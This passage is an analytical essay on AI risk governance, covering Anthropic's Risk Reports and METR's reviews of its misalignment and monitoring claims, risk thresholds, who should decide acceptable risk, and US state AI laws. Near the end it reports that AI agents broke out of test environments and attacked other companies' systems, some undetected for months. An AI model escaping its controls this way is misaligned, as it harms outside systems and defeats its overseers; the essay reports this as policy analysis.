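These gaps make it hard to predict what a company will do. An outsider who knows that Ana restricts products above a 5 per cent chance of danger can work out her decision from the evidence. With most AI companies, the outsider knows neither the threshold nor the probability the company would compare with it. The scores measure companies' written policies, not their behaviour, so a company with a vague policy may still act carefully. But outsiders would learn this only afterwards, as they did with Anthropic's delay in November.

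### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Under version 3, Anthropic explains its decisions mainly in its Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) grades most of its claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) in words. For example, it rates undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

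Readers can turn these words into very different numbers. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 per cent, which leaves at most a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe from this source (1% × the remaining 20%). Another might take them to mean 10 and 60 per cent, which leaves up to 4 per cent (10% × the remaining 40%), twenty times as much. Both could agree with every sentence in the report, including its overall conclusion that the risk is "low", and still disagree about whether it is low enough to release the model.

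Some of the evidence behind such conclusions never becomes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, and weighing it against public scrutiny is itself a value judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the argument. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed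 the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had reviewed the August report's section on misalignment a few weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

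Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

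A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment had already risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably rate the risk as "low" even if the risk were higher, another "low" rating should hardly change anyone's estimate of it.

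## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable?

Outsiders could judge a rating such as Anthropic's "low" more easily if somebody set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A government might rule that no release may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The companies' policies mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

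### Limits on harm and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on harm is more principled than a limit on a model's abilities, because harm is what people want to avoid and abilities are only a rough guide to it. A model that could help make a weapon may add little danger if few attackers can get access to it, while a weaker model that anyone can download may add more.

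Capability thresholds can also permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company's threshold for cyberattacks might correspond to a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and its threshold for biology to 1 in 10,000. If the company applied one limit on harm to both, it would see that it was neglecting cyberattacks. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at its results and then decide they are acceptable.

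The main difficulty is estimating the risk. There are few past incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many attackers there are and what they are capable of.

A strict limit also gives a company a reason to report a low estimate of risk. A company that cannot change the limit can still lower its estimate by assuming there are fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different people about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody is asked to estimate the total risk.

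Because of these problems, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then testing models against those. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept one extra biological attack per 1,000 years. If 200 people a year seriously try to make a weapon, and safeguards let one in ten of them get a model's help, then the model helps 20 people a year and may add at most 1 in 20,000 to each one's chance of success (0.001 / 20). Testers would look for a result that corresponds to that much help, and the company would strengthen its safeguards for any model that reached it.

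If 1,000 people try each year, however, the same limit allows only 1 in 100,000. Testers can check a capability threshold more easily than a risk threshold, but deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold still requires guessing the number of attackers.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is reasonable while risk estimates are so poor, but it lets the company overrule its own limit, so the company keeps most of its freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

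### Where a number could come from

Whoever sets a limit has to decide what it covers. American regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. If an AI company took a limit meant for all its risks and applied it separately to biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, it could accept about three times as much risk in total. Whoever sets the limit also has to choose a period, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes three years to build.

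Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, but these limits vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, 1 in 10,000 was unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations was 1 in a billion. An AI company that copied the British number could impose 100,000 times as much risk as one that copied the Swiss number, and both could say they had followed an established safety standard.

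A cost-benefit analysis would base the acceptable level of risk on AI's own benefits. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. But the analyst has to put a price on a life, decide how much future generations count, and compare scientific advances with harms such as disinformation. Maritime regulators used a simpler method. They took company revenue as the measure of benefit, estimated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. This would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the people who benefit are the same people who die.

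Regulators can also infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already take, such as driving. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences. But drivers choose to drive, benefit from it and have some control over the danger. Someone killed by a weapon that a stranger built with a chatbot's help did not choose the risk, so a regulator who treats the two risks alike has decided that consent does not matter.

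Asking experts how much risk they would accept avoids these calculations. A virologist can judge better than most people how likely an attack is, but knows no better than anyone else how many deaths faster medical research would justify.

At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed these problems with AI companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to their summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", and a bias towards numbers can conceal how much limits stated as probabilities depend on such judgements. Aviation's limit of one in a billion, for example, looks like a measurement but began with regulators deciding that the existing accident rate was good enough. Some participants doubted that AI could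 have similar limits, because it is new and has so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

### Disasters that could kill millions

Many regulators use a limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. If AI imposed that risk on each of the world's 8 billion people separately, about 8,000 would die each year. A 1 in a million yearly chance that everybody dies at once would give each person the same risk and cause the same number of deaths on average. Anyone who thinks the second situation is worse needs another limit for large disasters.

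The Dutch nuclear industry has one. An accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and for larger accidents the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, D:

acceptable yearly probability = (1 / 100,000) × (10 / D)²

A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would leave out the square. The table compares the two rules.

| Deaths | Limit without the square | Dutch limit |
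|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

Without the square, every row allows the same average of one death per 10,000 years. With the square, each death in a disaster that kills a million people counts 100,000 times as much as a death in an accident that kills 10. No study of reactors or AI models could show that this is the right weight. Some extra weight seems justified, because a disaster on that scale could also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, which is a reason not to add too much weight.

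Neither rule would suit AI without changes. When superforecasters and biosecurity experts imagined a trial in which AI greatly helped novices, their median estimate of the yearly chance of a major outbreak rose by 0.4 percentage points. For 100,000 deaths, the rule without the square allows a yearly chance of 1 in a billion, so this increase would be about 4 million times the limit. The world has several hundred times as many people as the Netherlands, but even if a regulator raised the limit by that factor, the increase would still be thousands of times too large.

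The square therefore makes no difference here, since AI would fail with or without it. The starting point does matter, so people who think AI's benefits justify a risk of this size would have to argue openly for a limit far looser than the one for Dutch reactors.

### What the public would accept

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), the Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel reports a survey that asked 933 Australians how much AI risk they would accept. By his account, half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI would solve climate change and let people live 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

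Half the public rejected a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even though the benefits offered in return were large. If "catastrophic" means that everyone dies, a person with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average from the risk and gain almost 20 from the benefits. An analyst who counted only years of life would therefore accept the offer. Those who rejected it may care about humanity's future as well as their own, object to gambling with other people's lives, or doubt the benefits. The other half did not refuse, so the public has no single risk tolerance that a regulator could adopt.

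The survey's best-known result is that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This is weaker evidence, because people give up nothing by agreeing. Noetel adds that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, based on forecasters' estimates. He puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year, which implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That figure is an average that spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster over many years. Noetel's comparison with aviation's yearly deaths gives every expected death the same weight, as the rule without the square does.

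Experts have mostly addressed how likely a catastrophe is, rather than who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Noetel cites estimates of 2 to 12 per cent by 2100 from forecasters, and of 2 to 25 per cent from AI researchers and company chief executives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment.

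UQ News (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on a larger set of risks. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. However, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. At $10 million a life, the figure implied by the American guidance on radiation, a million deaths would be 100 times as bad as $100 billion in damage. Somebody could sensibly accept a 1 per cent chance of the financial loss but not of the deaths, so these estimates cannot be compared directly with the Australians' answers.

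A chief executive who puts the risk at 25 per cent and keeps building AI may tolerate much more risk than the public does, or he may believe that competitors would build it anyway and that his own company makes the result safer. Asking AI companies' staff the Australian question would help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

Experts also expect more benefit from AI than the public does. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 84 per cent of AI experts, but only 44 per cent of the American public, expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care. For jobs, the figures are 73 and 23 per cent. So even if the two groups had the same values, the public would have reason to accept less risk, because it expects less benefit.

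### Whom 166 experts would choose

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how to set such limits (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI advisers, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 126 and 128 people answered each question about who should set thresholds.

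| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts firmly rejected leaving the decision to companies, even temporarily. Their support for panels is harder to interpret because the statement described panels that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, so nearly everyone could find someone they trusted on the list. The statement also did not specify who would decide if the members disagreed.

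The experts had no clear favourite among the methods for justifying a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, while revealed preferences scored −0.02. They also agreed (0.82) that limits from other industries might not apply to AI. They were more confident about what could go wrong, giving 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

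Participants wanted more input from academic and research institutions (1.43) than from the public (0.66). This preference is understandable for questions about how to test a model, but less convincing for setting a risk threshold, because the limit should partly reflect the public's attitude to risk.

Respondents from the private sector tended to disagree slightly with basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). Private-sector respondents were also less keen on companies having to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences are only suggestive, because there were at most about 25 private-sector respondents and many did not work for AI developers. The sample was also not random, and the survey's many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were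 a good idea.

### Knowledge, interests and consent

The best argument for letting companies decide is that they know the most about their models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the large AI labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. Companies can also act quickly. A company can cancel a release the day after a bad test, while a legislature might need a year to pass a law.

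Knowing a model well helps a company judge how likely harm is, but not how much risk is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on society's current values. Singhal objects that AI companies' policies leave this judgement to the developer. The objection would hold even if a company chose well, since a cautious company would still be choosing for everyone else. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue from a release while people outside it bear most of the harm if something goes wrong.

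Many people seem to share this concern. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent who trusted the federal government and 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company and had no evident reason to exaggerate this distrust.

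Regulators do not profit from releases, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. They may also have access to secret intelligence about attackers. But they depend on companies for information about the models, and need expert staff to check it. Politics also influences them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed when it proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, though many of them apparently do not trust it to decide well.

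Elected bodies have a better claim to speak for the people exposed to the risk because voters can remove them, though voters may not use that power. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician who accepted a reckless level of risk might therefore lose few votes. Most of the people at risk also cannot vote in the countries where the leading companies are based. For example, an outbreak that began with an American model could kill Australians.

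Legislatures are slow, but this matters less for risk thresholds than for capability thresholds. Testers may need new capability thresholds whenever models improve or attackers change their methods. A risk threshold, such as a limit on the yearly chance of a million deaths, can stay the same through many generations of models, because a million deaths would be as bad in 2030 as in 2026.

A government could also ask a citizens' panel, a group of randomly chosen people who spend several days hearing from experts and discussing the issue. The members would have no financial stake in AI companies and would not be running for office. They could also give reasons for their answers, which are missing from the Australian survey's percentages. Some participants in Schuett and colleagues' study worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This would be a serious problem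 if the panel had to estimate the chance of an attack, but less so if it had to judge what chance was worth accepting. However, a hundred people cannot consent on behalf of millions who never chose them, and whoever selects the experts can influence the result. Such panels therefore seem better suited to advising an elected body than to replacing it.

Koessler and colleagues separate the limit on harm from the tests, so different people could handle each. An elected body could set the limit with a panel's advice, a regulator could turn it into capability thresholds, and companies could run the tests and let outsiders check them. Each company could still be stricter and act at once when it found a problem. Californians seem to favour a similar division of work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and found support for involving industry in writing safety guidelines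 and for government rules requiring companies to test their most advanced systems.

This division would still leave some value judgements to the regulator rather than the elected legislature. A regulator who, to be safe, assumes 1,000 attackers instead of 200 makes the capability threshold five times as strict. The legislature could limit this discretion by requiring regulators to publish their estimates and any caution they have added.

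### Who decides in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by using another suitable method.

Under the Code, companies that sign set their own acceptable level of risk. In the commitment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they agree to specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide whether to go ahead. The commitment sets no common limit. This is close to the arrangement that the 166 experts liked least, except that a regulator can look at the result. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign must send the EU's AI Office a report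 on a model's safety and security before putting it on the market. The European Commission's power to demand information or access to a model, or to order a recall, was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Code is firmer about how hard companies must try. Companies that sign its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) acknowledge that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. The burden of proof therefore falls on a company that wants to do less, much as it did under Anthropic's policy when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. But the state of the art depends on what the industry has managed so far. A company could use the best safeguards anyone has and still leave a risk that most Europeans would refuse. Its own criteria would then determine whether it released the model, unless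 the Commission stepped in.

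## Should governments wait for better evidence before regulating AI?

The European Union adopted its rules for the most capable AI models before anybody could measure how dangerous those models were. Many lawmakers elsewhere have preferred to wait. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may pass rules that prove useless or harmful, while one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late.

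An early rule can regulate the wrong thing. A legislature might require safeguards only for models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and then find that developers get similar abilities from smaller models by letting them work longer on each answer. By then companies would have adapted to the rule, making it harder to replace. A late rule can fail because some mistakes are permanent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Laws also take effect slowly. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Commission's main powers over general-purpose AI models were due to begin.

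Companies go on releasing models while a government waits, so waiting has the same immediate effect as deciding to allow them. If the chance of serious danger is 10 per cent, a government that waits is behaving like Ben or Carl, and one that restricts models at once is behaving like Ana, who most fears missing a danger. Either choice therefore reflects a view about which mistake is worse, and it can also reflect a belief about how soon the evidence will arrive. Even someone as cautious as Ana might wait six months for a decisive study, but probably not ten years.

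### The case for a high standard of evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed mainly at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors, to be able to shut such a model down, and to withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the most expensive models were not necessarily the most dangerous. According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how the technology was developing.

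Others opposed the bill on similar grounds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That fairly described the published research. For example, in an experiment RAND published in January 2024, AI did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack.

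The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They therefore think policymakers should not make commitments based on such guesses. The enormous differences between forecasts of a major disease outbreak in 2028 give this view some support.

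Missing data weaken a confident claim that the risk is small as much as a confident claim that it is large. An official who accepts that the data support neither claim still has to choose a policy without probabilities. Decision rules that don't need probabilities, such as maximin, maximax and minimax regret, can recommend different policies. If she keeps the current rules, she has chosen a default, and the lack of data does not show that it is the right one.

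Martin Casado, a technology investor, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI compared with other computer systems. That is reasonable to want to know, but the evidence would arrive late. A legislature that waited for a laboratory trial like Active Site's would always be regulating an earlier generation of models.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, took a more qualified position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. A ban commits a government to much more than a reporting requirement does, so their standard would leave room for some early action. They also proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible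 policies, and a plan for matching policies to circumstances.

Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could disagree with these milestones or tell when anyone had reached them. For example, researchers had already published a large catalogue of AI risks, but it is unclear whether this completed the first milestone. The criticism matters because a government that doesn't say what evidence it needs can delay regulation indefinitely.

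The same 17 researchers, joined by three others, were more specific in 2025. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but now put as much weight on using policy to produce evidence. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggested agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which policies, which could let people who disagree about whether a danger will appear agree on what to do if it does.

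### Why the evidence may be one-sided

Casper and colleagues argue that researchers are more likely to discover some kinds of harm than others, partly because companies choose what to disclose. This would make a lack of evidence less reassuring than if every kind of harm were equally likely to be discovered. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, although other developers could have learned from one.

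Some evidence may never exist, because writing it down is risky for the company. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a possible fault could later help somebody sue. An engineer who takes this advice may mention a danger only in conversation, and a regulator who later asks for the documents will find no record of it.

Harms also differ in how easy they are to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot insults a group of people and train it to stop. The same chatbot may still associate the group with worse jobs or worse character, which is much harder to detect. A policymaker who acts only on established findings would address the insults but might miss the subtler prejudice, even if it affected more people.

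Unprecedented disasters are even harder to assess, because a technology can have a good safety record until the first one happens. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row (0.9⁹).

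Finally, the industry employs or funds many of the people who study it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of 100 influential machine learning papers. Those papers emphasised how well systems performed far more often than ethical principles or users' rights.

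These are good reasons to be less reassured by a lack of bad news, but they do not show how much harm the evidence leaves out. The bias also does not all run in one direction. Anthropic has published much of the alarming evidence about its own models, and a researcher who finds a frightening result may get more attention than one who finds nothing. A regulator who knows that the evidence is biased has reason to investigate further, but still has to find out what the harms are.

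### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations, each asking for firmer evidence before anyone acts. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren's letter about AI. The three are hard to tell apart when their subjects are removed. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped the company play down the urgency of acting on smoking, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

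Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because people who sincerely doubted a danger would write much the same thing. Strong evidence had already discredited the tobacco industry's position. In 1964, a year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General published a review of thousands of articles. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker was about nine to ten times as likely to get the disease as a non-smoker. By contrast, Lofgren could point to a real gap in the evidence, because nobody in 2024 had anything comparable to show that AI models would cause mass casualties.

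Climate change is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted damage from greenhouse gases before they could detect it. Like AI researchers now, they wanted to prevent a harm they could not yet prove. But their predictions came from well-established physics, while AI researchers have no similar theory for calculating the chance that a given model will escape human control.

The history still helps distinguish a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic. Someone who sincerely wants evidence should be able to say what finding would change her mind, and should support attempts to look for it. Bommasani and colleagues meet the second condition, since they have called for testing and disclosure. A company that demanded proof of harm while fighting every requirement to publish its own test results would not. Casper and colleagues instead point out that five of the 17 people who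 signed the 2024 article had ties to companies that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article more carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

### Disclosure first, limits later

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, though it does not always. But they think poor evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation, because it produces the missing evidence.

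Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register their most capable models with the government, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare companies' safety records, which would give companies a reason to keep good ones. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures and Britain only one.

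The example of the officials Ana, Ben and Carl can show why people with different values might accept this compromise, and where they might still disagree. They again face a product with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and can require the strong test, which is wrong about one product in 201. The table gives losses on a scale where a needless restriction counts as 1. Without the test, Ana restricts the product, while Ben and Carl allow it.

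| Official | Cost of a missed danger | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Ben | 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Carl | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

All three would support the test if its burden were 0.05, although they disagree about whether to restrict the product today. Carl would oppose the test if its burden were 0.2. The compromise narrows the disagreement because it is less burdensome than a restriction, but people who fear a missed danger less will still accept less of a burden to avoid one.

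The table also assumes a good test. The weak test from the earlier example would be worth nothing to any of them, since neither result would change anyone's decision. Many AI evaluations are closer to the weak test than the strong one, so a law that requires them may produce a lot of paperwork but change few decisions. Such a law may still be worthwhile if regulators use the results to develop better tests.

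A safety test is valuable only if somebody can act on the result. A government that can make companies disclose a danger but cannot stop a release has to rely on customers, courts or embarrassment to restrain them. Giving it the power to stop releases would mean adding a substantive rule, which would reopen the argument about how much evidence is enough.

Casper and colleagues say that, at worst, a registration rule would create some unintended paperwork for certain companies, which they consider practically negligible. That is convincing for registration, but an outside assessment costs much more. If complying with a full set of rules cost $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20 per cent. Legislators can exempt small developers, but a small developer might still release a dangerous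 model, so the decision depends on how much risk legislators will accept for the sake of competition.

Governments also have to decide which incidents companies must report. If the law covers only incidents that injure people, regulators won't learn about near misses that could have warned them. If it covers all unusual model behavior, a small office may receive thousands of reports and overlook the important one. This choice also affects later decisions, because harms that nobody has to report will seem to lack evidence.

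### How the compromise became law

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had used their advice to expand another bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

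SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The companies must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

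Under SB 53, each company sets its own thresholds in its framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its commitments. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid companies to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. As under the EU's Code of Practice, developers still largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

Critics thought the law also did too little to produce evidence. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, which made whistleblowers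 a weaker source than they seemed. Winshell's earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), says that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill as a whole. Newsom himself said that it "does a little, not enough".

New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on changes that removed the ban, and she signed the act that December. Large developers must write and publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new state office will oversee the developers. Illinois has since passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three states' laws as built around transparency,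 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The most detailed study of how to carry out such laws is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, since the law lets the state learn about risks before committing to stricter rules. Singer and colleagues think its success will depend on officials' early choices, such as which companies to include, how much detail to require in the frameworks, and which incident reports to look into first. They also want California to improve model testing, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. They disclose that one of the writers now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI, which illustrates how hard it can be to find experts with no connection to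 the companies.

The definition of an incident has already caused problems. As Newsom signed it, SB 53 counted a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it caused death or bodily injury. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, in some cases undetected for months. A developer might not have had to report such an attack if nobody was hurt. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom asked officials for advice on widening the definition to cover these cases.

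### Calls for mandatory testing

In the same order, issued on 18 September 2026, Newsom asked whether California should require outside evaluators inside AI companies and a "kill switch" for their most capable models. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, and attributes the change to growing public alarm after the agents' attacks.

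Newsom may have acted because the evidence he was waiting for had arrived. The attacks showed that agents could evade their developers' controls outside a test. But nobody had observed the mass casualties that SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent, so he may also have lowered his standard of evidence. As a likely candidate for president in 2028, he had political reasons to respond to the alarm. He never specified in 2024 what evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

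Officials delivered their recommendations in November. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. They also recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit AI that designs its own successors. Alondra Nelson, who had signed the 2024 article asking for a high standard of evidence, was one of the four experts who advised on the report. These are still proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

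Several of the proposals go beyond the compromise. A duty to test a model is a process rule, but a power to shut it down is a substantive rule, as is a minimum standard that a model must meet before it can be sold. Whoever writes that standard must decide how good a result has to be, which is the same judgement about acceptable risk that SB 53 left to companies.

Governments and companies elsewhere have made similar demands. In September, leaders and ministers from at least 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories also want the United Nations to consider a new body that could check compliance and bring countries together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States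 and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, did not sign.

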